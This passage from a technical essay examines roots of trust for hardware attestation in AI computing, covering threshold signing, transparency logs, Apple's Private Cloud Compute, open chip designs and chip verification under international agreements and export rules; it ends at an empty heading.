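Outsiders might still learn no more than they do today. The Connectivity Standards Alliance keeps its roots' practice statements confidential but may provide a redacted version on request. The public can see who is on the list but has to trust the alliance's judgement of how they work. The alliance also represents its members' interests when it develops the policy, so the companies under review help to write the rules.

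Approval does not stop a listed company from certifying a fake device. The alliance can respond if someone discovers the fraud, but the false certificate works until then. Matter's certificates also identify a product but do not describe the software loaded on it, so an AI consortium would also need a system for measurements and reference values, which the manufacturers currently provide.

### A government root

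The United States runs a PKI for its classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security requirements for these networks, lays out the rules in its *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* (version 1.3.3, October 2014). The National Security Agency (NSA) operates the root on the committee's behalf. Other agencies run authorities below the root or obtain certificates from a shared provider.

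Servers, routers and firewalls can receive certificates under this root. A certificate typically identifies the device by a network name or address, or by its model and serial number. Each device has a sponsor, a named person who is responsible for access to its private key. A new sponsor has to accept this responsibility explicitly. The chip makers' certificates have no such sponsor, so outsiders can't tell which employee approved a particular chip.

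The government can also accept other roots. A body of member agencies keeps a list of approved trust anchors and their permitted uses. It compares outside public key infrastructures with its requirements, and the NSA director decides whether to trust them. The NSA's root can then sign a certificate for the outside authority, much as an old root can sign a new one. An authority has to pass an audit before it begins work. The Committee on National Security Systems does not allow waivers, so a practice that breaks the rules can be allowed only by changing the policy.

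This arrangement keeps unregistered machines off a network. It shows that an agency recognises a particular device, but not which software the device has loaded or whether its chip contains a back door. A government that wanted hardware attestation under its own root would have to check each chip first, as a PKI owner does in the Open Compute Project's draft, and would rely on the manufacturer during that check.

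The root is also unavailable for most AI services. CNSS limits these certificates to US government business and, apart from some for cross-certified partners, to information at SECRET or below on SECRET networks. A regulator that wanted to certify commercial AI servers would need a new root, and customers in other countries might not accept it. Some states may prefer national roots for the chips themselves.

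### Evidence of the data centre

An ordinary attestation report does not include the machine's location, so a user cannot rule out that someone has attached an interposer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a second root, held by the cloud provider. The provider certifies the TPMs in its own machines, so a valid TPM signature is evidence that the machine is in one of its data centres.

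An attacker might combine TDX evidence from a machine at home with TPM evidence from a rented cloud machine. To prevent this, the design compares the measurements in the two sets of evidence. TDX and the virtual machine's TPM both record the start-up software, though in different registers:

| What the measurement covers | TPM registers | TDX measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware image | 0 | Launch measurement |
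| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | Register 0 |
| Kernel, start-up files and parameters | 2 to 5 | Register 1 |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | Register 2 |

The measurements may not match directly, so software inside the trust domain computes comparable ones from the TPM's event log. The verifier then checks one chain up to Intel's root and the other up to the provider's, and compares the measurements. A matching firmware image alone is not specific enough to link the two.

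Some customers rent a whole server and run their own hypervisor. For them, the design adds Intel TXT, a feature that measures the hypervisor as it starts. The TPM's signing key is usable only if that measurement is correct, so a customer who alters the hypervisor loses access to the key.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX and formally proved that the link holds even if the host's software is malicious. The design does not yet suit AMD's processors, which record a measurement at launch but have no registers that software can extend later. Arm's CCA has suitable registers, but the researchers knew of no CCA hardware on the market.

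The user has to trust the provider to certify only TPMs in its own buildings and to keep attackers away from the machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument is plausible when a bank or an AI start-up rents machines from a large cloud company and its own customers need assurance. It is much weaker when an AI company vouches for its own data centre.

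If the link between the TPM and the trust domain fails, the user still has the ordinary TDX evidence. The second root can therefore add assurance without removing any, as long as the verifier still requires that evidence.

### Combining trust anchors

A verifier that accepts several kinds of evidence needs to know who stands behind each. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, distinguish three types:

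| Type | What lies between the chip and the relying party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | Only the manufacturer's certificate chain | AMD's chain from its root to the VCEK |
| B, provider-mediated | A credential or verification service of the cloud provider | A provider's signed token about its own machine |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | An online service that the manufacturer runs | A signed result from NVIDIA's remote verifier |

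One machine can mix types, such as type A for the CPU and type C for the GPU. The draft requires the machine's operator to disclose the type for each piece of evidence, and each relying party decides which types to accept. By default, end users accept only type A, because they did not choose the cloud provider. A user who follows this default has to reject results from NVIDIA's remote verifier and find another way to check the GPU's certificate chain. DigiCert's service fits none of the three definitions, because DigiCert is neither the cloud provider nor the chip's manufacturer.

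Spina and colleagues also specify that a server with eight GPUs must produce a report for each one, and that if any GPU fails attestation, the whole machine fails. This protects against a weak component, but each GPU still relies on a single manufacturer root.

A relying party would need certificates for the same chip from different roots to catch a false certificate. The Open Compute Project's draft would allow this, because a device with several PKI owners can produce evidence under each owner's certificate. The relying party would also need a rule for how many roots must agree.

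Suppose three independent roots each have a 1 percent probability of certifying a particular fake chip. The figure is invented, and the first line uses the formula from the previous section:

any one root is enough: 1 − 0.99³ = 0.029701, or 2.97%

at least two must agree: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

all three must agree: 0.01³ = 0.000001, or 0.0001%

If a verifier adds two other roots but keeps the manufacturer's as an alternative, it accepts an attestation that chains to any one of the three. Requiring all three makes a successful forgery 10,000 times less likely than relying on a single root.

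Requiring all three roots makes a verifier less likely to accept a fake chip but more likely to reject a genuine one. A root's owner might refuse a genuine chip because of a mistake, an outage or political pressure. If each owner does so with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, a verifier that requires all three roots will reject about 3 percent of genuine chips, because one refusal is enough. A verifier that accepts any one root will reject a genuine chip only if all three owners refuse it, which has a probability of one in a million.

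The table below adds a case in which the roots are not independent. Each root now has a 0.5 percent risk from a false certificate issued by a manufacturer that all three rely on, and a 0.5 percent risk from its own mistakes.

| Rule | Fake chip accepted, independent roots | Fake chip accepted, shared manufacturer | Genuine chip refused, independent roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one root | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
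| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.51% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 2.97% |

If the roots are independent, requiring two of the three to vouch for a chip makes it rare to accept a bad chip or reject a good one. The best rule depends on which error would do more harm. A company about to release the key to its model's weights might require all three, while a hospital that would lose its diagnosis service if a good chip were rejected might prefer two.

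Requiring all three roots loses most of its benefit when they rely on the same manufacturer, with the risk falling only from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Adding more roots that rely on that manufacturer cannot reduce it further, because they would all accept the same false certificate.

Many combinations of the arrangements above would add signatures but no new information about whether the chip is genuine. This happens, for example, when an operator checks only the manufacturer's certificate chain on delivery and a certificate authority later checks the same chain. An operator that compares the chip with separate delivery records adds some new information. A data centre's owner knows where the machine is, which the manufacturer does not, but usually cannot tell whether the silicon matches the design.

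Organisations can also share risks that do not appear in their certificates. They might buy HSMs from the same supplier or use the same verification software, and a flaw in either could affect them all. Three companies in one country could receive the same secret government order. A relying party that wants independent roots has to check the organisations' suppliers and legal obligations as well as their certificate chains.

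## How can control of a root be divided and made visible?

If everyone who vouches for a chip relies on the manufacturer's certificate, the manufacturer can deceive them all. Another approach leaves the manufacturer's root in place but limits what its holder can do alone or in secret. The manufacturer can share control of its signing key with other organisations, let auditors examine its procedures, record what it signs in a public log, or publish the chip's design.

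### Threshold signing

*Threshold signing* divides a private key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can sign together. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief has to steal three shares, and the root keeps working if two holders lose theirs. The signature looks like any other, so verifiers need no new software.

The usual way to divide a key comes from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 31. The owner hides the key in a formula with two random coefficients, here 3 and 2:

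f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 31)

The five holders receive f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. The key is f(0), and the first three holders can calculate it from their shares:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 1 × 3 = −24, which equals 7 (mod 31)

Two holders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some parabola through their two points.

If the holders pooled their shares like this for each signature, the whole key would exist on one computer, which could copy it. Threshold signing avoids this. In a Schnorr signature, one of the simpler types, the private key x appears only in the formula

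s = r + cx

where r is a random number used once and c is a hash that covers the message. Each holder applies the formula to their own shares of r and x. The weights 3, −3 and 1 then combine the three results into a complete signature, and nobody ever has the whole key. Threshold protocols also exist for RSA and ECDSA, though the ECDSA ones are more complicated.

#### Who would hold the shares?

If signing required three of five key shares, a chip maker might keep two and give one each to a cloud company, a certificate authority and a university. The chip maker could then sign only with the consent of at least one outsider. But the three outsiders could sign without the chip maker, which it would probably not accept. It could prevent this by requiring its own signature as well as the group's, although verifiers would then have to check both.

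In a k-of-n scheme, any k holders can sign, and any n − k + 1 can block a signature by refusing. With 3-of-5, both numbers are three. With 4-of-5, a forgery needs four dishonest holders, but two can stop the manufacturer from certifying anything. Revocation may need a separate key with a lower threshold, because waiting for a third holder to respond could give a thief more time.

An existing root key is hard to convert to shared control. Its owner can split the key into shares but cannot prove that nobody kept a complete copy. It is safer for the holders of the shares to generate a new key together, which requires replacing the root.

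#### What a threshold does not cover

A root key signs new intermediate keys so rarely that its holders could meet and read what they are signing, as participants do in the DNSSEC key ceremonies. Intermediate keys sign the routine certificates. AMD's certificate service uses an intermediate key for every request, and NVIDIA keeps several at each manufacturing facility to certify devices directly. If only the root key requires a threshold of holders to sign, someone who controls an intermediate key could still certify a fake chip alone.

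The manufacturer could apply the threshold to intermediate keys too. The holders' computers would then approve thousands of requests a day. The threshold would add protection only if each holder checked the requests against its own record of what the factory made. Otherwise, the computers would sign whatever the manufacturer sent.

Threshold signing also doesn't protect against someone copying a chip's secret in the factory. Honest holders will certify the chip because it is genuine, and anyone with the copy can then sign false evidence without their help. The manufacturer may have such copies itself. According to *DCAP Attestation Verification*, a set of unsigned working notes, Intel puts two secrets in each SGX processor, keeps one for attestation and promises to forget the other. Intel would still have the secret it kept even if its root key were divided.

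### Certificate policies and audits

A *certificate policy*, such as the one for Matter devices, sets out the rules that a root's holder promises to follow. It usually covers how the holder generates and stores keys, who may use them, what it checks before issuing a certificate, how quickly it revokes one, and who audits it. An auditor can then check whether the holder follows these rules. If a manufacturer never promised to require more than one person to use its root key, an auditor can't find it in breach for letting one employee use the key alone.

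NVIDIA lists certificate policies on its device identity site. The certificate specifications from Intel and AMD show programmers where to find the firmware version in a certificate, but don't specify how many people it takes to use the root key.

Browser makers demand much more from the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. These authorities must publish a practice statement and pass an independent audit every year. An auditor must witness the creation of a new root key or watch a recording of it. An authority that learns a website's private key has leaked must revoke the site's certificate within 24 hours.

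Browser makers can enforce these rules by removing a root. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Verifiers have less power over a chip maker than browsers have over a certificate authority. A website can get a certificate from another authority in minutes, but a cloud company that rejects Intel's root has to replace its Intel processors or give up attestation on them. Large customers have more influence before they buy the chips, when they could require a published policy and a yearly audit as a condition of the order.

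### How a transparency log works

A transparency log can give outsiders a record of every item, whereas an audit happens after the fact and usually covers only a sample. Website certificates already have such a system, Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed. *RA-WEBs* (2024), a paper on attestation for web services, explains that Chrome and some other programs trust an authority only if it discloses all its certificates. When a certificate is submitted, the log returns a signed promise to publish it within a fixed time. Website owners can search the log for certificates they never requested.

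Readers need to know that an entry is in the log and that the operator has not changed older entries. They can check both without downloading the whole log, because the operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)

AB = H(A || B), CD = H(C || D)

head = H(AB || CD)

The operator signs the head, which depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends D and AB, which form an *inclusion proof*. The reader hashes entry 3 to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed head. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of 100 million entries needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes if each has 256 bits.

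A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the operator adds entries 5 and 6, which combine to EF:

new head = H(old head || EF)

A reader who kept the old head needs only EF to check the new one. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the check would fail.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for a victim and one for everybody else. Both would pass these tests, so the victim would have to compare heads with other readers to notice. Independent witnesses can do this for everyone by signing only heads that are consistent with the ones they signed earlier. According to a blog post by Sachde, browsers trust the operators instead of checking that each promised certificate appears in the log. They ask for promises from two logs, so that a single dishonest operator is not enough to deceive them.

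### What could a chip maker log?

Chip makers could log more than certificates:

| Entry | What readers could detect | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chip certificates | Two certificates with different keys for one chip and firmware version, or more chips than the factory made | A false certificate that resembles a real one |
| Firmware hashes | A version that only one customer received | A hidden fault in the version that everyone received |
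| Reference values | Different values for the same release | A published value for harmful firmware |
| Revocations | A chip that the manufacturer rejected without explanation | A silent refusal to issue a certificate |

The log helps only if verifiers reject anything that is not recorded in it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for processing data from many users' devices, applies this rule to software. A device can reject a program unless the log contains the service provider's signed approval of it. Anyone who monitors the log can therefore identify every program the device might accept.

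If the same rule applied to chip certificates, the manufacturer in the law firm example would have had to log its false certificate, along with the invented chip identifier 77f0…. That entry would be permanent, but someone would still have to recognise it as false. Website owners can do this because they know which certificates they requested, but an invented chip has no owner to check the log.

Readers would therefore need a second record to compare with the log. For example, data centres could register the chips they receive, so that readers could spot an identifier nobody had claimed. The dishonest provider could claim 77f0…, but its name would then be on record, and an inspector could ask to see the chip.

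A public log of chip certificates would show how many chips a manufacturer makes, which the manufacturer may want to keep secret. Logging only a hash of each certificate would not hide that number, but outsiders could learn little else from the log. A verifier that has a certificate could still check that it is in the log.

A log cannot undo damage. A client that accepts a false certificate exposes its data immediately, even if someone finds the log entry the next day. A thief who has copied a chip's secret does not need a new certificate, so nothing suspicious appears in the log.

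### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) processes AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It is the fullest working example of these measures, though it does not include threshold signing. Apple says in *Private Cloud Compute* that it records the measurements of all PCC software in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the related updates for users' devices come out, if that is sooner. New software can therefore handle requests before outsiders can examine it.

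Apple also checks the hardware before it certifies a server. An audit report that Apple (2026) published describes the later steps:

1. Manufacture. Apple takes high-resolution images of the server's components, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering.
2. Arrival. Several Apple teams examine the server again at the data centre and compare records from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
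3. Ceremony. People from three separate Apple teams must take part. They use a program that can check thousands of servers in one session, and each server has to pass five checks. The program also compares each server's measurements with the log.
4. Certification. A certificate authority that Apple keeps offline signs the server's certificate. Apple also checks that its HSMs have not issued any certificates outside these ceremonies.

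Under the three-team rule, no single employee can certify a false server by following the normal process. But all three teams work for Apple, so a single order from its management or a court could cover them all. A threshold scheme with holders outside Apple would make it harder for one order to cover everyone needed.

#### What the auditor examined

Ernst & Young, the auditor, concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple (2025) had already published a similar report for the year to July 2025. The audit did not test physical security at the three companies that host some of the servers, or the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services.

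Ernst & Young wrote the report for Apple's management, business customers and members of one of Apple's research programmes. Other readers, including ordinary iPhone users, can learn from it how Apple certifies servers, but they are not allowed to rely on it. They must accept that they use it at their own risk, and the auditor accepts no responsibility towards them.

#### Making a false server less useful

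Someone with a false server certificate would probably want to read a particular person's requests. PCC makes this difficult by hiding who sent each request. A relay run by another company conceals the device's network address, and the device shows it is authorized using a credential that does not identify its owner. The device encrypts each request for only a few servers, which Apple's load balancer chooses without knowing who sent the request. According to Apple, a single compromised server could decrypt only a small portion of requests.

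This protection works even if no one discovers the false certificate. Other AI services could copy it, except where the server has to know who the customer is, as when a law firm logs in to an account.

#### What outsiders have found

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes reviews by the company itself, by a third party and by the wider community, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has all three. Researchers can run PCC's software in a test environment on a Mac. SecurityWeek reports that this environment also lets them inspect releases and check the log's consistency.

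In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied the software on users' devices and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol. They could not compile Apple's source code and compare the result with the shipped programs, because Apple publishes only part of the code and its builds are not reproducible.

The researchers also found differences between Apple's published material and the running service. PCC uses one-time tokens to authorise requests, but they could use the same token two to five times. Apple's source code contains a signature check on another token, yet the servers accepted that token with its signature blanked out. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token, but these faults show that reading the source code is not enough to know which checks a server performs.

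Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested a different limit. Apple uses PCC to develop and authenticate photographs, so the software there needs access to the unencrypted image. The researchers built a small model of this service with two programs. Both developed the photograph, but one kept nothing and the other kept a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust an AI model during training.

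The researchers entered both programs in the log and ran them on 27 photographs. Both programs passed every check and returned identical files, but the researchers could reconstruct the second program's 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly from the gradient. The experiment did not use Apple's servers and does not show that Apple keeps such data. The two programs had different measurements, so an expert could have used the log to examine the second one and find the extra code. A phone that only checks for a log entry cannot tell the programs apart.

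#### PCC on Google's machines

Until 2026, Apple supplied all the hardware for Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's Titan security chip helps verify how the machines start. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots from independent companies.

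Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, the closest existing example of the chip log described above. Forging a TDX quote on a machine at home would not add that machine to the ledger, but Apple did not specify in its announcement whether users' devices check the ledger themselves. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Husain and Nguyen point out that the additional roots also mean trusting more companies, firmware and supply chains. As with the combined roots in the previous section, a second root adds protection only if an attacker has to defeat both.

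Google runs its own service, Private AI Compute, on its TPUs. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and planned to add more ways for outsiders to verify it. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts, including the transparency log and how the service matches programs against the log.

#### What Apple still controls

Apple designs PCC's original servers, runs the certificate authority and approves all PCC software, including the software on Google's machines. It also writes the operating system that runs the checks on the user's device. If Apple gave one person an altered version of iOS that skipped the checks, the log would not show it. A user who does not trust Apple's verifier cannot choose another, whereas a company that rents an AMD server can write its own.

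Even so, Apple has made several kinds of misuse harder to hide. It cannot secretly give PCC servers new software as long as users' devices enforce the log, and issuing a false server certificate would require cooperation between teams or a break-in that the HSM checks failed to detect. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA could adopt some of these measures for their chip certificates without giving up control of their roots.

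### Open chip designs

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs, so outsiders can read the circuit descriptions and the first code the chip runs at startup. They can check how the chip derives its keys, when it locks its secrets, and which firmware it will accept.

An open design is particularly useful for start-up code in read-only memory, because nobody can patch that code later. Researchers had to reconstruct how AMD's Milan processors handle their root seed, and they found flaws years after the chips went on sale. With an open design, researchers could look for such flaws before production starts.

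A published design does not prove that a delivered chip follows it. Between the two, several companies make changes or additions that outsiders cannot easily see:

- The chip's designers add parts that the open project does not supply. Caliptra, for example, is one block in a larger processor and depends on that processor for its fuses and memory.
- Software converts the design into a layout of transistors and wires, partly from components whose details the factory keeps secret.
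- The factory makes the chip, and someone burns secrets and settings into its fuses.

Nobody can check a chip by hashing it, as they could a program. The chip can report a hash of its firmware, but a malicious circuit could report the expected value. A laboratory can examine the circuits directly, but it usually has to destroy the chip by removing its layers one at a time. Apple's images of server components can help reveal a swapped or added part, but a small change inside a chip would be much harder to see.

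Open software is easier to match to what a machine is running. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google describes an open-source host stack (the software beneath the virtual machines) that it built with Apple for PCC. If outsiders can rebuild such software byte for byte, they can compare its hash with the machine's measurement.

Open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan don't remove the need for certificates, because someone still has to certify that a chip's key is in real hardware.

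### TRACE

Even if manufacturers published more, a relying party would have to combine records in many formats. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a common format. OPAQUE (2026), which leads its development, announced in August that it had contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators.

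A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies that applied, the class of data involved and the tools an AI agent used. The format builds on existing standards, including the IETF's work on attestation and on transparency logs for software. A company that moves an AI agent from an AMD machine at one cloud provider to an Intel machine at another could keep the same type of record, and an auditor could examine the records from both machines with the same program.

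If a relying party keeps the full evidence, not just a positive result, misuse could be easier to discover because an investigator can recheck the evidence after someone reports a leaked key or a false certificate. Shared records would also make it easier for customers to notice that two of them received different reference values for the same firmware.

OPAQUE reports that developers downloaded the reference library more than 135,000 times in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE.

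The company's chief executive says TRACE can prove what AI agents "actually did". As with a model's hash, the proof depends on the measured software that writes the record. If that software has a fault or omits a tool, the record can be wrong even though the signature is valid.

TRACE also depends on the manufacturer's roots being trustworthy. The server that deceived the law firm could put its false certificate and invented measurements into a correctly formatted TRACE record, and a verifier that trusted the manufacturer's root would accept it.

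## What changes when a state does not trust the manufacturer or its government?

A bank that distrusts its cloud provider can still rely on attestation if both of them trust the company that made the chip. Two states with an agreement on AI may not have a chipmaker they both trust. NVIDIA and AMD design their processors in the United States and have most of them made in Taiwan. A Chinese inspector who receives valid evidence from an American data centre has to consider that the US government may have ordered the manufacturer to certify a false key.

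The inspected state also keeps the hardware in its own buildings, often for years. It can assign its best laboratories to an attack, guard the building and forbid the staff to talk, whereas a cloud company that attached an interposer to a customer's server would risk lawsuits and lose business. Researchers have extracted chip keys without any of a state's advantages, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

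The inspected state may fear the chip itself too, so the two sides worry about different things:

| Chips under inspection | What the inspecting state fears | What the inspected state fears |
|---|---|---|
| US chips in the United States, inspected by China | The manufacturer certifies false keys on government orders | Inspectors learn commercial or military secrets |
| US chips in China, inspected by the United States | The operator extracts a chip key and forges evidence | Hidden functions that spy on the operator or switch the chip off |
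| Chinese chips in China, inspected by the United States | The manufacturer certifies false keys on government orders | Inspectors learn commercial or military secrets |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users may all work together against a foreign inspector on their government's orders. RAND, a US research organisation, released the working paper before formal peer review.

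States verifying an agreement would also need more from attestation than cloud customers do. If two states promised to run certain safety tests on every large model before releasing it, their chips could sign certificates linking each model to its code, data and test results, much as PAL\*M does on a small scale. But a state could train another model and produce no certificate for it, so the chips would have to record every large job. The RAND researchers think secure boot might achieve this if nobody could ever switch it off.

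### What an agreement would ask of the root

If the factory generates the chip keys, its government may demand copies. A chip can generate its own key instead, but a designer who can predict the output of the chip's random number generator can compute that key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists secure key generation among the problems that arise when neither the designer nor the factory is trustworthy.

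In principle, both states could contribute to each key. Caliptra's field entropy already lets an owner add random data to a chip after delivery. With two contributions, the key could depend on

H(factory secret, state A's random value, state B's random value)

and nobody could compute it without all three inputs. Each state would have to program its value without letting the other see it. This would not help if the inspected state later read the finished secret out of the chip.

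Firmware is a separate problem because the designer normally signs the updates and could use one to falsify a genuine chip's measurements. The RAND researchers conclude that an agreement needs a secure way to revoke the designer's signing key. They note that cryptographic systems commonly support revocation, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. But revocation also blocks legitimate security patches until another key replaces the revoked one, and a chip with only one key hash in its fuses cannot accept another key. The two states would have to agree on spare keys, and on who holds them, before the factory makes the chips.

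The inspecting state also cannot take its reference values from a designer it distrusts. The RAND researchers suggest that the two states emulate a correct start-up together inside a protected environment and record the resulting measurements. The inspected state would not have to reveal its code.

#### Taking chips apart

Inspectors would need to know that the chips match their published design and that the design has no back door. To check that the chips match, a laboratory can dismantle one, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the RAND researchers propose that laboratories work in parallel and examine only the parts that matter for security. These should include the memory that holds the first start-up code, because malicious firmware can hide its own changes when it reports on itself.

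Finding a back door in the design requires attacks by experts and mathematical proofs about the circuit. The inspectors would also have to check the chip's speed, because a designer who understated it could give its own government more computing power than the agreement allows.

Dismantling destroys a chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a state has 10,000 AI chips and inspectors take 300 at random. If someone altered 1 percent of the chips, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is about

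1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951, or 95%

If someone altered only ten chips, the probability would fall to about 26 percent. At $30,000 per chip, the price the RAND researchers use for an H100, the sample would cost $9 million.

Inspecting a sample of chips is therefore effective against a back door built into many of them, but much less effective against forged attestation. Forgery takes only one copied chip key, and copying a key leaves no trace in the silicon that inspectors could see under a microscope.

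The RAND researchers doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips will be robust enough. Flaws in hardware usually cannot be patched. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many H100s would cost $120 billion. They also found that most of the open problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

### FlexHEG and other chip designs

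An agreement might limit how much computation a state uses to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and describes three designs that would count a chip's calculations. The best known is FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), which Petrie and colleagues proposed. It puts a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip.

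Petrie has also proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would disable part of the chip unless it received a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in NVIDIA's GPUs.

| Design | Whose key matters | How to replace the key | What is not ready |
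|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Several parties, who would have to approve enforcement together | By a procedure they agree on, if the guarantee processor allows it | The enclosure, and the effect on the chip's speed |
| Embedded blocks | Whoever signs the licences | With new chips, unless the designer included spare keys | A working prototype, and protection for blocks across the whole chip |
| Existing counters | NVIDIA, which signs the firmware | In the same way as NVIDIA's other firmware keys | Protection against tampering, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging |

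The entries in the replacement column depend on where each design keeps its keys. The embedded blocks store the licence issuer's public key in read-only memory, so nobody can change it after manufacture. For FlexHEG's guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, in which a treaty organisation could install its own identity as the owner.

Unlike ordinary attestation, licensing lets the issuer disable another country's AI industry by withholding its signature, because the chips slow down or stop without regular signed permission. To guard against this, FlexHEG would require several parties to approve enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder form of licensing, in which the inspected state issues licences from a small set of its own chips while the inspecting state monitors all communication with them. The inspectors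 would know about each licence but could not refuse one.

Ansari rates on-chip counting as technically plausible but notes that it has no working prototype, and concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that these measures may not stay feasible that long, because they are feasible only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

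Ansari proposes that tampering with the hardware be detectable, not impossible, as in the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But if inspectors check a chip every six months and find a broken seal, they have to doubt all the attestation evidence it has signed since their last visit.

### Checks on models in use

Limits on training do not cover how a state uses a finished model, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms for models in operation. It finds that 15 of them rely on technology that companies already use commercially, but this readiness depends on a cooperative operator. It rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, because the state can subvert attestation or lie about which model it is using. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed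 exactly on five.

States can jointly set up certificate authorities and recognise each other's certificates, which Ansari notes no single jurisdiction can do. Each participating state would have to accept the shared authority's root, and all of them would have to agree again to replace it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for a multilateral institution similar in role to the IAEA, backed by chip-level attestation such as FlexHEG. The argument matters most to states outside the US–Chinese rivalry. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. Most other states would have to rely on a root that someone else holds. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties all make the transition difficult.

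### US rules on chip location

Members of the US Congress have already proposed attestation-like checks on chips abroad, though without an agreement with the countries concerned. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a mechanism that can show whether someone has smuggled them to a prohibited destination such as China.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could remove evidence before the inspectors arrive. *Nvidia Privately Told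 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists the alternatives as company attestations and location signals from the chip. "Attestation" here apparently means a company's own declaration rather than signed evidence from hardware.

#### How a chip can show where it is

A location check can use the time that a message takes. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and waits for the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after t milliseconds means that

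distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away by optical fibre, or 900 kilometres by a radio link at the full speed of light. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make it seem closer.

The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and checking it relies on the manufacturer's root key. But a smuggler who has extracted the chip's key can use a small computer in Singapore to sign replies for a GPU in Shenzhen, and the timing will be consistent with the GPU being in Singapore.

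Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built its own location software, which customers can choose to install. The software uses the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs and the delay in their communication with NVIDIA's servers. It was due first for the Blackwell generation. NVIDIA would both hold the root key and run the servers that estimate the location.

#### Where the bill stands

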